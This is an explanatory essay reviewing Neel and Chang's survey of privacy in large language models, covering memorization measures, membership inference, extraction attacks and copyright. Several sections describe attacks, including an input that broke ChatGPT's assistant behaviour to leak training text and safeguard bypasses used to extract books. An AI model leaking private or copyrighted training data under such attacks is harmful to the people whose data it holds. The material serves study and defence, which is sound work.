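# Seth Neel and Peter Chang's survey "Privacy Issues in Large Language Models"

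## What the survey covers and how it sorts the literature

"Privacy Issues in Large Language Models" surveys technical research on how language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, leak the text they were trained on, and on what developers can do about it. Seth Neel and Peter Chang of Harvard Business School posted the first version on 11 December 2023 and the fourth and last on 30 May 2024.

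Several developments had made the subject urgent. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave the general public access to a language model. In July 2023, the comedian Sarah Silverman and others sued OpenAI and Meta for copyright infringement, and that October the White House issued an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI. The European Union's data protection regulation already gave people a right to have their personal data erased, but it was far from clear what a company owed them once it had trained a model on that data. American regulators had given one answer in 2021, when a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required a facial recognition company to delete both its users' data and the models it had built from that data.

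### What a language model keeps

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any run of tokens the model gives a probability to each token that could come next. Multiplying these along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

$$\Pr(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

The numbers in the model that determine these probabilities are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. A training program works through a body of text, the training data, in batches and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. If these adjustments make a particular sentence extremely probable, the model effectively contains that sentence, even though it holds no file of the text, and someone who types the opening words may get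 the rest back. Memorization here means that the model stores information about specific training text in a way that lets someone detect or recover it.

Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, developers use a very large general corpus, much of it scraped from the internet. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on a smaller dataset, such as a hospital's clinical notes, chosen for a particular purpose. Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning data is more likely to be text that nobody meant to make public. The model also trains on this data last, and models are least likely to forget recent examples. Public text raises problems too, since people can post someone else's private details, or share something for a narrow purpose without knowing it will be used to train a model.

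### From storing to deleting

Neel and Chang begin with how to define memorization and what makes it worse. The risk factors they collect include model size, dataset size, how often a text is repeated in the dataset, the length of the user's prompt, and how late in training the text appears.

The survey covers attacks next. Membership inference means deciding, from a model's behaviour, whether a given text was in its training data. The attacker must already have the text, so Neel and Chang treat a successful attack more as a warning sign than as a violation in itself. That seems too mild for some models. If the training data was a set of patient records, then, as Smith and colleagues note, learning that a particular record was among them can already reveal something about the patient. Extraction, which means getting the model to output training text word for word or nearly so, is the more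 obvious threat. An attacker can combine the two by having the model generate thousands of passages and then using membership inference to pick out those likely to be copied from the training data.

The survey then covers defences used during training. The main one is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any training outcome. Neel and Chang discuss it alongside federated learning, in which users' devices keep the data and send only weight changes to a central server. After a chapter on copyright, they finish with machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been used, with less computation than retraining.

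The survey's reasoning is that models store text and attackers can recover it, so a developer must either keep the text from being stored or remove it afterwards. Copyright is the least obvious topic to include, because a published novel contains no secrets and its author objects to copying, not exposure. The survey includes it because the same stored passage causes both privacy and copyright problems, and because one of the main technical proposals for copyright closely resembles differential privacy.

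### Trained with it, trained without it

One comparison turns up in chapter after chapter, and it is worth having clearly in mind before any of the evidence.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model has memorized a sentence. A high probability does not settle it, since any decent model gives "I love you" a high probability. What matters is how much of that probability comes from this sentence having been in the training data, and answering that takes a second model, built in the same way without the sentence. The most direct version in the survey is counterfactual memorization, a definition that Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2021) took over from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman:

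$$\mathrm{mem}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{X\ni s}\big[\ell(A(X),s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{X'\not\ni s}\big[\ell(A(X'),s)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the training procedure, $X$ and $X'$ are random portions of the training data with and without the sentence $s$, and $\ell$ scores the resulting model on $s$. The averages are there because both the choice of data and the training itself involve chance. (Neel and Chang call $\ell$ a loss, which looks like a slip. Loss falls as a model improves, so a memorized sentence would come out below zero, while the scale they describe runs from 0 for no memorization to 1 for perfect memorization. With accuracy in place of loss the formula does what they want.)

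The other uses are variations on this:

- In the stronger forms of membership inference, the attacker builds or borrows stand-in models, some trained with the text and some without, and works out which group the target resembles.
- Differential privacy demands that the two models be hard to tell apart whichever record is removed. The permitted gap is a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, so a smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger privacy.
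- Near access-freeness, a copyright criterion from Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak (2023), limits how much likelier a model's output may be than under a model that never saw the protected work.
- An unlearning method succeeds if its result is close to indistinguishable from a model retrained from scratch without the deleted data.

Some definitions don't need the second model. A string is "$k$-eidetic memorized" if an attacker can extract it and it appears in at most $k$ training documents. Checking this requires one model and a searchable copy of its training data. The limit of $k$ documents is based on the assumption that a string found in thousands of documents is unlikely to be private.

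The comparison requires retraining, which Neel and Chang say can take up to several weeks and cost millions of dollars for a modern large model. Outsiders who study a commercial model also usually lack its training data. Researchers can train both versions of a small model many times, but for a large released model they need a substitute for the version they don't have. They might use a different model, text written after training ended, or a copied passage too long to be a plausible coincidence. A mathematical guarantee removes the need for a second model by bounding the difference in advance for every possible record. How much to trust a result on leakage depends a good deal on which of these methods the researchers used.

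### Scope, and the claim to be first

Neel and Chang cover only work that develops algorithms, proves theorems or runs experiments. They briefly discuss how law shapes the way researchers pose the technical problems, and their copyright chapter covers only US law. They acknowledge that they may have missed recent papers because the field moves fast, and they keep a public list of the papers they cover. Many of the experiments they report use models that were small even when the survey was written, such as GPT-2, BERT and the older recurrent networks called LSTMs, which matters when applying the figures to the systems of 2026.

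Neel is also an author of several papers the survey reviews. They include a method for deleting data with a few further steps of gradient descent (2020); in-context unlearning (2023), which changes the prompt but not the weights; and MoPe (2023), a membership inference attack that adds random noise to the weights and measures how much worse the model then predicts a text. Neel and Chang criticize some of this work. They write that MoPe needs full access to the weights, which they call a very strong assumption, and that even then it achieves almost nothing when the attacker has to keep false positives very rare. In their conclusion, they doubt that in-context methods can handle large numbers of deletions.

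Neel and Chang's abstract calls their work the first survey of privacy in large language models, but Smith and colleagues had posted theirs about two months earlier, in October 2023, and described it as "the first technical survey" of language-model privacy. In a revised version, they narrowed this to the first systematization of knowledge on data privacy for large language models. The word "large" hardly justifies Neel and Chang's claim, since the October text already dealt with attacks on BERT, GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, and Neel and Chang themselves spend pages on LSTMs and word embeddings.

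The survey by Smith and colleagues sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, the access the attack needs, the type of model and the phase of development under attack, so readers can quickly see which combinations nobody has tried. Neel and Chang give more space to definitions and algorithms, and they cover copyright and unlearning in a chapter each.

### Is privacy wider than memorization?

A more serious complaint is that surveys of this kind leave out important harms. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have fixated on leaks of training data when other harms are more pressing. They point first to companies that collect conversations by default, and to breaches at those companies. In January 2025, for instance, security researchers found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database publicly accessible, with over a million lines of logs that included chat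 histories. They also warn that agents, meaning models that act through other software, can be tricked into passing on private data they have permission to read. Finally, they warn that people can use models to investigate others. In one of their examples, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment in a web page's code, and pet names are a common answer to password-recovery questions.

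To show the imbalance, Mireshghallah and Li gathered the proceedings of eight leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and computer security from 2016 to 2025. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to pick out the papers on AI privacy and sort the resulting 1,322 into five kinds of incident.

| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Training data leaking from the model | 48.4% |
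| Users' chats exposed through the provider | 43.6% |
| Personal traits inferred from ordinary text or images | 5.8% |
| Leaks through agents, retrieved documents and prompts | 2.0% |
| Scattered public facts gathered about one person | 0.2% |

The overall imbalance is too large to be an artefact, but the detailed figures need careful interpretation. The top category includes differentially private training, unlearning and the theft of models, so it is much broader than verbatim memorization. The second consists largely of federated learning, encryption and other ways to avoid collecting data centrally. Mireshghallah and Li accept that these methods would in principle protect users' chats, but object that they do little about consent or court orders while services continue to collect data centrally. The ten-year period also begins six years before ChatGPT, when there were no language-model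 agents to study, so the average understates recent interest in them.

People also sorted a sample of 50 papers and found 96% agreement with GPT-4.1, but this check is weakest for the smallest categories. A random sample of 50 would contain on average one paper about agents and most likely none about gathering scattered facts. A count of papers also cannot show which harms are worse, so Mireshghallah and Li rely on incidents and argument for that.

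The stated subject of Neel and Chang's survey is mostly what a model reveals about its training data, and the survey covers this thoroughly. It also touches on private text in prompts. It has only one paragraph on inferring personal traits, which describes a single study. Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled each by hand with traits such as age, sex, occupation, location and income. They then gave several language models the comments from each profile and asked them to infer the traits. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time across all traits.

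This attack doesn't depend on memorization and would work equally well on comments written yesterday, so neither differential privacy nor unlearning protects against it. (The name "attribute inference" can be confusing, because other researchers use it for attacks that recover traits of people in the training data.) Neel and Chang remark that a human investigator could do the same, so the models only speed up an existing risk. This is the weakest judgement in the chapter, because the time and skill needed for a manual search used to limit it to a few targets, and cheap automation removes that limit. Mireshghallah and Li make this point when they describe surveillance becoming available to anyone. They cite a fad of April 2025 in which ChatGPT users uploaded photographs of dim bars and random street corners and often got the correct location back.

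The objection therefore holds against the survey's title, which refers to privacy issues in general, but much less against the scope Neel and Chang set. Mireshghallah and Li think the danger from verbatim copying of pre-training data is overrated, but they agree with Neel and Chang that memorization of fine-tuning data is a real risk. Fine-tuning data is also where private records are most likely to be.

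### What Neel and Chang left open

In their conclusion, Neel and Chang describe the basic questions as largely unresolved, including how dangerous attacks are in practice. Models clearly memorize a great deal, but the attacks reported against language models were weak compared with those against image classifiers and similar systems. Neel and Chang worry both that personal data will be exposed by accident and that policymakers and developers will overreact to a risk that exists mainly in theory.

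Neel and Chang consider differentially private fine-tuning promising, but the evidence comes from few domains, and they ask whether the results will hold in others. They call private pre-training largely unsolved. On copyright, they ask how anyone could verify that a particular output is fair use of particular training texts, and how to trace an output to its sources well enough to pay their writers.

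Neel and Chang have two concerns about unlearning. Existing methods are heuristic, so someone has to find a way to verify that the data is gone. The methods also have to handle the size of commercial models and the number of unlearning requests. Methods based on gradient descent need access to the weights, which companies increasingly restrict, and updating a large model is expensive even for the company that owns it.

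## Controlled experiments on memorization and membership inference

A researcher who knows a model's training data can check whether a sentence was in it and count the copies. One who controls the data can also isolate the effect of training on a text, by flipping a coin for each pair of similar texts to decide which one to include. The included and excluded texts then don't differ systematically in any other way, so any consistent difference in how the model handles them must come from the training.

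*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) introduces a family of open models built on this principle. The main ones have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Half trained on ordinary web text. The other half trained on the same text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted, each a randomly chosen number of times from 0 to 256.

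In October 2026, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled experiment, described in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The Allen Institute for AI had released OLMo 2 1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, along with its training data, recipe and data order. Banaei and colleagues repeated a late 50-billion-token stage of that training, swapping in one document from each of 7,814 pairs. The two documents in a pair had similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which one went in. The rest of the data stayed the same, so the institute's own model could serve as the version that had never trained on these documents.

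### Three measures of memorization

Neel and Chang sort the definitions of memorization into three groups. The simplest is extractability, which means that some prompt makes the text the model's most probable continuation. $k$-eidetic memorization also limits how many training documents can contain the text. Taken literally, the definition of extractability is too broad, because a prompt that asks the model to repeat a sentence would make that sentence extractable. In practice, researchers prompt with the words that came just before the text in training.

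Exposure can pick up weaker traces. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted random strings, which they called canaries, in training data. They then ranked each canary against all the strings they could have planted instead:

$$\mathrm{exposure}(s)=\log_2|\mathcal{R}|-\log_2\mathrm{rank}(s)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible strings, and the string with the highest probability under the model has rank 1. One of their canaries was "The random number is 281265017". Nine digits allow a billion strings, and $\log_2 10^9$ is about 30, so a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30 bits. A canary ranked 1,000th has about 20 bits, which is still a serious leak, because an attacker who tries the candidates in the model's order needs 1,000 guesses, while guessing in random order would take half a billion on average.

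Google's engineers could use the test before release. In Smart Compose, the company's email-completion model, a canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. Researchers still use exposure for fine-tuned models. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to secret codes planted in fine-tuning data, because a code can rise in the ranking before the model outputs it. But the measure needs a list of equally plausible alternatives, so it works for planted codes but not for a page of a novel.

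The third measure is counterfactual memorization. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) scores a model by the share of tokens it predicts correctly, which confirms that the loss in the survey's formula is a slip. If that share is 90% after training on a text and 30% without it, the original formula gives 0.6. If the loss is 1 with the text and 3 without it, Neel and Chang's formula gives −2.

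Zhang's team measured counterfactual memorization, which is how much better models do on a document when it was in their training data. They trained 400 models on each of three datasets, giving every model a random quarter of the documents. Unusual text, such as tables or passages in capitals, scored highest. Boilerplate with many near-copies scored low because removing one copy changes little, so a much-copied advertisement can be easy to extract and still have almost no counterfactual memorization. This measure suits privacy, where the concern is one person's record, better than it suits copyright.

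### What makes memorization worse

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters the openings of training passages and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Neel and Chang report that memorization rose by 19% for each tenfold increase in model size, but the paper's figure is 19 percentage points. The model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, so a model ten times larger would complete 59% if the increase were 19 points, but only about 48% if it were 19%. Neither figure applies to typical training text, because the sample deliberately overrepresents passages that appear many times in the training data.

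Neel and Chang also misread the control in this experiment. They write that GPT-Neo performed better than GPT-2 models of the same size but did not memorize more. In fact, GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while GPT-Neo completed 40%. GPT-2 had trained on different data, so its 6% is an estimate of how much any decent model could guess, and most of the remaining 34 percentage points must be memorization.

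Prompt length matters almost as much. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the passages when given a 50-token prompt and 65% when given a 450-token one. Few attackers will have 450 tokens of a private document, but an auditor who tests only short prompts will miss much of what the model has memorized.

Duplication has the largest effect. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models produced a string with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. A model trained on deduplicated data produced about one-twentieth as much training text.

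Ten copies can produce a thousandfold jump because the probabilities of a passage's tokens multiply, so small gains per token compound. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average gain in log-probability per token grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 for one copy to 0.159 for eight. Over 50 tokens, those gains would make a passage about 3 times as likely after one copy and nearly 3,000 times as likely after eight.

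Wei and colleagues used the Hubble models to study the effect of dataset size, which the survey could treat only briefly. The same number of copies led to less memorization in a dataset of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Even among 100 billion tokens, though, 16 copies of a biography were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model to pick out a missing personal detail almost every time when given the rest of the biography. Another version of the model, trained on paraphrases instead of exact copies, also revealed personal details, which a test for verbatim text would have missed.

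### Do models forget?

The last risk factor is when a text appears in training, and the survey reports conflicting results on this without resolving them. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, found that attacks on examples from early in training gradually stop working. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tried to use partial training runs, which take less compute, to predict what the Pythia family of models would memorize. Neel and Chang summarize the result as showing that nearly everything a partly trained model had memorized was still memorized at the end of training. They point out that Jagielski's team had removed duplicates from the data, which could explain the difference.

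Later experiments support that explanation. Wei and colleagues trained six models in which the inserted texts appeared during only one part of training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, more of them could be extracted than when they were spread throughout training.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines why Pythia retains memorized text. For memorized passages with more than five copies, training on other text keeps undoing the memorization, and the passages stay memorized because the model repeatedly trains on them again. A few passages with five copies or fewer stay memorized because updates from other text hardly affect them. The evidence comes from 32 passages of each kind and from simulated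 updates, so the mechanism needs more testing, but it would explain both of the older results.

In the OLMo 2 experiment, a researcher who tested only the finished model could easily miss forgetting altogether, because documents from early and late in the stage were about equally detectable. Checkpoints saved during training show that the early documents had faded much more. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of roughly 24,000 updates reached a peak gain of 0.084 per token and kept 21% of it, while those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at 0.022 and kept 82%, so both groups ended at about 0.018. The training recipe makes smaller and smaller changes to the weights as it goes on, so early documents affect the model more but have longer to fade, and in this recipe the two effects happen to cancel.

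Wei and colleagues recommend putting sensitive data early in training. This is sensible for pre-training data but does not help with fine-tuning data, which by definition comes last.

### How membership inference works

The simplest membership inference attack uses the model's loss on a text, which is the average negative log-probability of its tokens. The attacker picks a threshold and labels every text with a lower loss a member, meaning it was in the training data. This attack can mislabel common phrases as members, because any decent model gives them a low loss even if they weren't in its training data.

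A reference model, trained without the text in question, corrects for this. The attacker compares the probabilities that the two models assign:

$$L(s)=\log\frac{p_{\text{reference}}(s)}{p_{\text{target}}(s)}$$

A strongly negative value suggests membership, because the target predicts the text much better than the reference does. Researchers often summarize an attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah and colleagues (2022) raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.90 by adding a reference model when they attacked a model trained on intensive-care notes.

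One reference model cannot show how much the loss would vary by chance. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, uses many:

1. The attacker trains dozens or hundreds of reference models, each on a random half of a large pool of text, so that about half the models have trained on any given text.
2. For the text in question, the attacker fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that did not.
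3. The attacker measures the target model's loss on the text and divides its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second.
4. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker calls the text a member.

LiRA identified over ten times as many members of a GPT-2 model's training data as the loss threshold did when both methods wrongly labeled 0.1% of unseen texts as members (a false-positive rate of 0.1%). Neel and Chang thought LiRA would probably take too much computation to use on large language models.

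### A benchmark that could detect dates

Since few attackers can train even one reference model, researchers have looked for signals in the target model alone. Weijia Shi and colleagues (2023) proposed Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text, typically the bottom 20%. The thought is that unseen text usually contains a few words the model finds very improbable, and training text contains fewer. (The survey describes the method as using the "lowest log losses", which would select the most likely tokens.)

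Shi's team tested Min-K% on their WikiMIA benchmark. Its members are Wikipedia text from before 2023, and its non-members are text about later events, which the models could not have trained on. Min-K% reached AUCs of 0.67 to 0.72. Neel and Chang warned that an attack might be detecting a text's date rather than its membership, because the world had changed between the two periods.

Their concern was justified, since Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr (2024) beat the best reported attacks on several such benchmarks with classifiers that did not use the model. In Hubble, which selects members at random, Min-K% scored only 0.53 to 0.54 on text inserted once into the largest model's training data. It took 64 copies for the score to exceed 0.99.

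Date differences are probably only part of the problem. Banaei and colleagues mention a benchmark, OLMo-Detect, that matches members and non-members on date, vocabulary and quality. Min-K% still averaged 0.66 on it, but fell to 0.527 on the OLMo 2 pairs, which also match on difficulty. Much of the Min-K% score seems to reflect how hard a text is to predict.

### Over 4,000 models

These attacks may have failed because they used little compute, and a stronger one might succeed. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, settled this question for small models by running LiRA at an unprecedented scale. They pre-trained over 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture on random subsets of a web corpus. Each attack used 128 reference models, because doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.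 To imitate ordinary pre-training, they trained each model for one pass through its data, with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters in the target model | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA beat guessing at every model size, but its AUC was always below 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected AUC to stay roughly flat across sizes and could not fully explain why it rose and fell instead. When they kept the dataset fixed, larger models were more vulnerable, so the result does not mean that larger models are safer.

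Repeating training data raised the attack's score above 0.7. For a model with 44 million parameters, the score rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. For a 140-million-parameter model, it reached 0.797 after ten passes. Neel and Chang had suggested that single-pass training was one reason attacks on language models were weak, and these results support that. Fine-tuning commonly makes several passes over a small dataset, so the low scores for pre-training are weak evidence that a hospital's notes would be safe if used for fine-tuning.

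Hayes and colleagues also took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, of which 713 were, and calculated how hard each would be to extract. Even for the easiest member, an attacker with the first 50 tokens would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. They found no correlation between how easy a text was to detect and how easy it was to extract. This result is limited because it comes from a 140-million-parameter model trained for a single pass, from which almost nothing could be extracted. The experiment shows that a text can be detectable without being extractable, but it cannot show whether the passages that a larger model reproduces are also easy to detect.

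### One document or thirteen

In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues had a reference model trained on the same data apart from the swapped documents, which no real attacker has. Their main results concern 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, with one document from each pair inserted once. This single exposure had a measurable effect. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, and its tokens became about 2.2% more probable on average relative to the partner's.

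The trace is rarely clear enough to identify a particular document. Ranking the documents by their gain gives an AUC of 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the attack identifies only 3.8% of the members because the gains vary too much between documents. Adjusting for the noise in each document and setting a separate threshold for each kind of source raised that rate to 31.4%, though for full arXiv papers it was still only 12.5%.

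The rarity of members makes an accusation weaker still. Suppose that one text in 100 is a member and someone screens 10,000 texts with the basic attack. It flags about 4 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 others, so under 4% of the flagged texts are members:

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.038}{0.01\times 0.038+0.99\times 0.01}\approx 0.037$$

Collections are a different matter, because the noise averages out. The mean difference within pairs is 0.71 times its standard deviation. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting real use (80% power), the standard formula gives the number of pairs needed:

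$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{0.71}\right)^2\approx 12.3$$

Thirteen pairs are therefore enough. A publisher with hundreds of articles could in principle prove what the author of one article could not.

But the publisher would need a good reference model and properly matched texts. The test needs 87 pairs when the reference is the checkpoint the institute had published from before this training stage. Poor matching harms the test more than a poor reference does. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, and the model improved by 0.042 per token on arXiv papers it had never seen, more than the 0.023 that came from training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data over 99.9% of the time.

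### From small models to the largest

All of these randomized experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters. The largest Hubble runs used 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Larger models memorize more from the same data, but they memorize a text less when it makes up a smaller share of the training data, so it is hard to predict whether memorization will rise or fall when a developer increases both model and dataset size. The zigzag in the LiRA results is a good reason not to extrapolate from small models to large ones.

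Commercial models also undergo a lot of further training before release. In the OLMo 2 experiment, 89% of the average effect remained after the full recipe of instruction training and reinforcement learning. This suggests that such training does not remove the evidence, but the experiment tested only one recipe on one small model.

Outsiders attempting membership inference on a commercial model usually lack a reference model similar to the target and often cannot see its token probabilities. Extracting training data requires only the model's output, so researchers have tried it directly on commercial models.

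## Text recovered from released models, and copyright

An extraction attack produces training text that the attacker may never have seen. Neel and Chang trace the standard version to Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2020). The attacker has the model generate many passages, ranks them by membership inference, removes duplicates, and checks whether the top-ranked passages are training text.

Carlini's team tried to recover training text from GPT-2. OpenAI had not released the training data, but it came from public web pages, so the researchers could verify what they found. They first ranked generated passages by the probability the model assigned them, and only 9 of the top 100 were training text. This ranking favoured common phrases and trivial numbers. They then compared that probability with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink each passage, which moved repetitive text down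 the list. With this ranking, 59 of the top 100 were training text, and starting each passage from a snippet of web text raised that to 67.

The team combined three ways of generating text with six ways of ranking it and checked at most 1,800 passages. They found that 604 were memorized. Of these, 46 named individuals in text other than news, and 32 gave someone's contact details.

Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, found that ranking matters much less when the attacker already knows how the target passage begins. They took 1,000 passages that each appear once in the training data of GPT-Neo 1.3B, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and had it generate 20 versions of the next 50. Choosing the version to which the model assigned the highest probability was right 50.8% of the time. They tried ten other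 scores on eight models, and none beat that rule by more than about half a percentage point. All 20 candidates continue the same passage, so they probably include few of the stock phrases that had misled the ranking on GPT-2.

Membership scores were more useful for judging which of the top choices were correct. Nearly half were wrong, and a real attacker would not know which. The best score, which compares a continuation's probability with and without the true opening, ranked a correct choice above an incorrect one 88% of the time, compared with 83% for the model's plain probability. The benchmark's designers picked passages that are fairly easy to extract, so these success rates don't apply to ordinary training text.

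The same researchers also fine-tuned two small models on emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Given the text that came before a phone number, Llama 3.2 1B completed 33.5% of the numbers that appeared once in the fine-tuning data, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B completed 44.8%. For numbers that appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. The Enron emails have been public for years, so some may have been in the models' pre-training data. Even so, completing a third of the numbers that appeared only once is a high rate for models this small.

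### From open models to ChatGPT

In November 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues published an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT. Neel and Chang call it the first extraction attack on a production model, meaning one that a company offers to the public with its safeguards in place. Nasr's team also attacked several open models. They prompted each one a billion times with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and searched its training data for the 50-token outputs. ChatGPT's training data is secret, so they searched a large collection of public datasets instead. Their count of memorized outputs for ChatGPT is therefore a lower bound.

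Memorized text made up as much as 1.4% of the outputs of some models with about 7 billion parameters. RedPajama 7B produced memorized text seven times as often as GPT-Neo 6B, a model of similar size.

The usual audit prompts a model with the true opening of a training passage. An outsider rarely has that opening, so the audit could greatly overstate the practical risk. For GPT-Neo 6B, however, random snippets recovered 35% of the text that researchers could recover with true openings. They also recovered some passages that the model did not complete when given their own openings, so the audit misses some recoverable text.

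ChatGPT at first seemed much safer because its later training had trained it to answer as an assistant instead of continuing a text. Nasr's team found an input that stopped this behavior, and the model then produced training text at a much higher rate than the open models. They collected 10,000 passages this way. When they gave the chat model the original openings of those passages, it did not complete them, but a related model with different fine-tuning did. A standard audit would therefore have missed the training text still stored in the chat model's weights.

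### Whole books

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four production models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short passage from the start of a book, so everything after that came from the model. To score the result, they looked for word-for-word matches in the same order as in the book, joined matches that only a few words separated, and threw away any joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words:

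$$\text{near-verbatim recall}=\frac{\text{matched words in the remaining passages}}{\text{words in the book}}$$

These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Safeguards bypassed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

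The table's figures can't be used to rank the models by risk, because the settings differed between models and each figure comes from a single run. Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven copyrighted books, most of which they chose because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized them heavily. Even so, most experiments recovered 10% or less. But a small percentage of a novel can be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4.0%, for example, is about 3,200 words.

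Nobody outside the four companies can compare these models with versions that never saw Harry Potter, so the evidence of memorization has to come from the length of the matching text. Suppose a model that never saw the book could guess each next word correctly half the time, which is far too generous. It would produce a given run of 100 words with a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it correctly.

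A long match therefore proves that the model trained on the passage and still stores it. Failing to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't store it. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it produced other memorized passages when the researchers changed their procedure.

### Five words or 37

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to write passages from plot summaries, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, with single passages of over 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, which suggests that they had memorized it in earlier training.

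A. Feder Cooper, who also worked on the study of production models, disputes the percentages. Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the percentages include every run of five or more words that a book shares with any of 100 outputs per excerpt. Extraction researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. On the generous assumption above, a model would guess a given five-word run once in 32 tries.

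Cooper also objects that the prompts were detailed summaries of the excerpts being tested, so a model could rebuild short phrases from the names and events in the prompt. Liu's team discounted runs of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but this misses words the model rearranged. Cooper wanted them to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, where any score would be a false positive.

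In the current version of Liu and colleagues' paper, coverage in the tests across authors averaged 48.5% of a book, but 76.6% of the covered words lay in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% lay in passages of 50 words or more, or roughly 3% of an average book. A few books are very different, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where long passages from GPT-4o cover 68.9% of the book.

Liu's team also scored books against outputs the models had written for unrelated books. The average was 11.1%, so chance overlap explains only part of the 48.5%. But the prompts for those outputs summarized the unrelated books, so this check can't show whether hints in a book's own prompt raised its score. The team found that summaries closer to the original did not lead to longer matches, but that test used only the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper's objection is mainly about short matches.

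Both sides accept that models store long passages from copyrighted books and that fine-tuning can make models output them. They disagree about whether a total consisting mostly of short matches measures memorization, and about whether the output could replace the book. Liu and colleagues think extracted text could well substitute for the original. Cooper replies that the fragments are scattered, that putting them in order requires a copy of the book, and that the GPT-4o tests alone would have cost about $11,500. Cooper is right on both points for the average book. Cost is a weaker argument in general, since Ahmed and colleagues spent $2.44 to get three-quarters of Harry Potter from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

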